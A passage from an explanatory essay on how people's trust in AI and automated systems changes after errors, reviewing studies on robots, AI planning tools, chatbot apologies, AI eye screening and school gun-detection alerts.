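Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. The puzzles in Tabatabaei's experiment took about 30 minutes, and Naderi's students spent up to two hours in the laboratory. None of the participants had to keep working with the same robot afterwards. Ethics rules also required Tabatabaei's team to make every failure harmless, so the results show how people forgive a misplaced puzzle piece but may be weak evidence of how they would forgive an injury.

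The few longer studies are somewhat encouraging. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite research by Kahr and others in which logistics professionals came to trust an AI planning system more over time, even though the system remained imperfect. They had learned to anticipate its suggestions and make small corrections. Guards who deal with 20 alerts a day could learn what a scanner tends to flag in the same way, but a principal who sees six alerts a year has little chance to.

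Getting used to a system can hide its faults. Staff who have grown used to false alarms may report that they trust the system again when they have only found a quick way to dismiss its alerts. A rise in trust without a rise in performance is a warning sign, unless trust was too low to begin with.

### The people who are checked

Operators can learn from experience, but the people a system checks rarely see enough of it to do the same, and they may not even judge the machine. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 157 people played students choosing courses with a human adviser. All of them ended up with a valid timetable, but in some versions the adviser first overlooked an invalid course, and then either the adviser or an AI assistant caught the mistake.

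People who had seen the mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to return, but they did not trust the AI significantly more when it had caught the error. The task lasted only about 17 minutes and the AI was always right, so the evidence is limited. Still, it suggests that pupils might give a school little credit for adding a careful second check to its gun detection system, and would instead remember the guard or police officer who stopped them.

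The kind of apology people want after an error may also depend on how the error affected them. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. They generally preferred an apology that explained the mistake, but when the chatbot had given a woman stereotyped career advice, they favoured one that acknowledged the harm. Participants judged a story about someone else, and the study measured which apology they liked, not whether it restored trust. Still, a pupil handcuffed by police after a software error may care less about why the error happened than about whether anyone admits the harm it did.

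Beede said patients in Thailand didn't much care whether a person or an AI read their images, and cared more about what the visit would be like. A shorter wait and no needless trip to another clinic would probably matter more to them than a gain in accuracy they could not see. A quick result may also encourage patients to act on it. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up as those in a comparison group. Attendance is a form of reliance but doesn't necessarily show trust, because patients may go out of worry about their sight, whatever they think of the software.

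None of these experiments followed people a system had harmed, such as Taki Allen at Kenwood High School. A run of correct decisions could reassure the officials who review the alerts, but pupils don't see the alerts that officials rightly dismiss.
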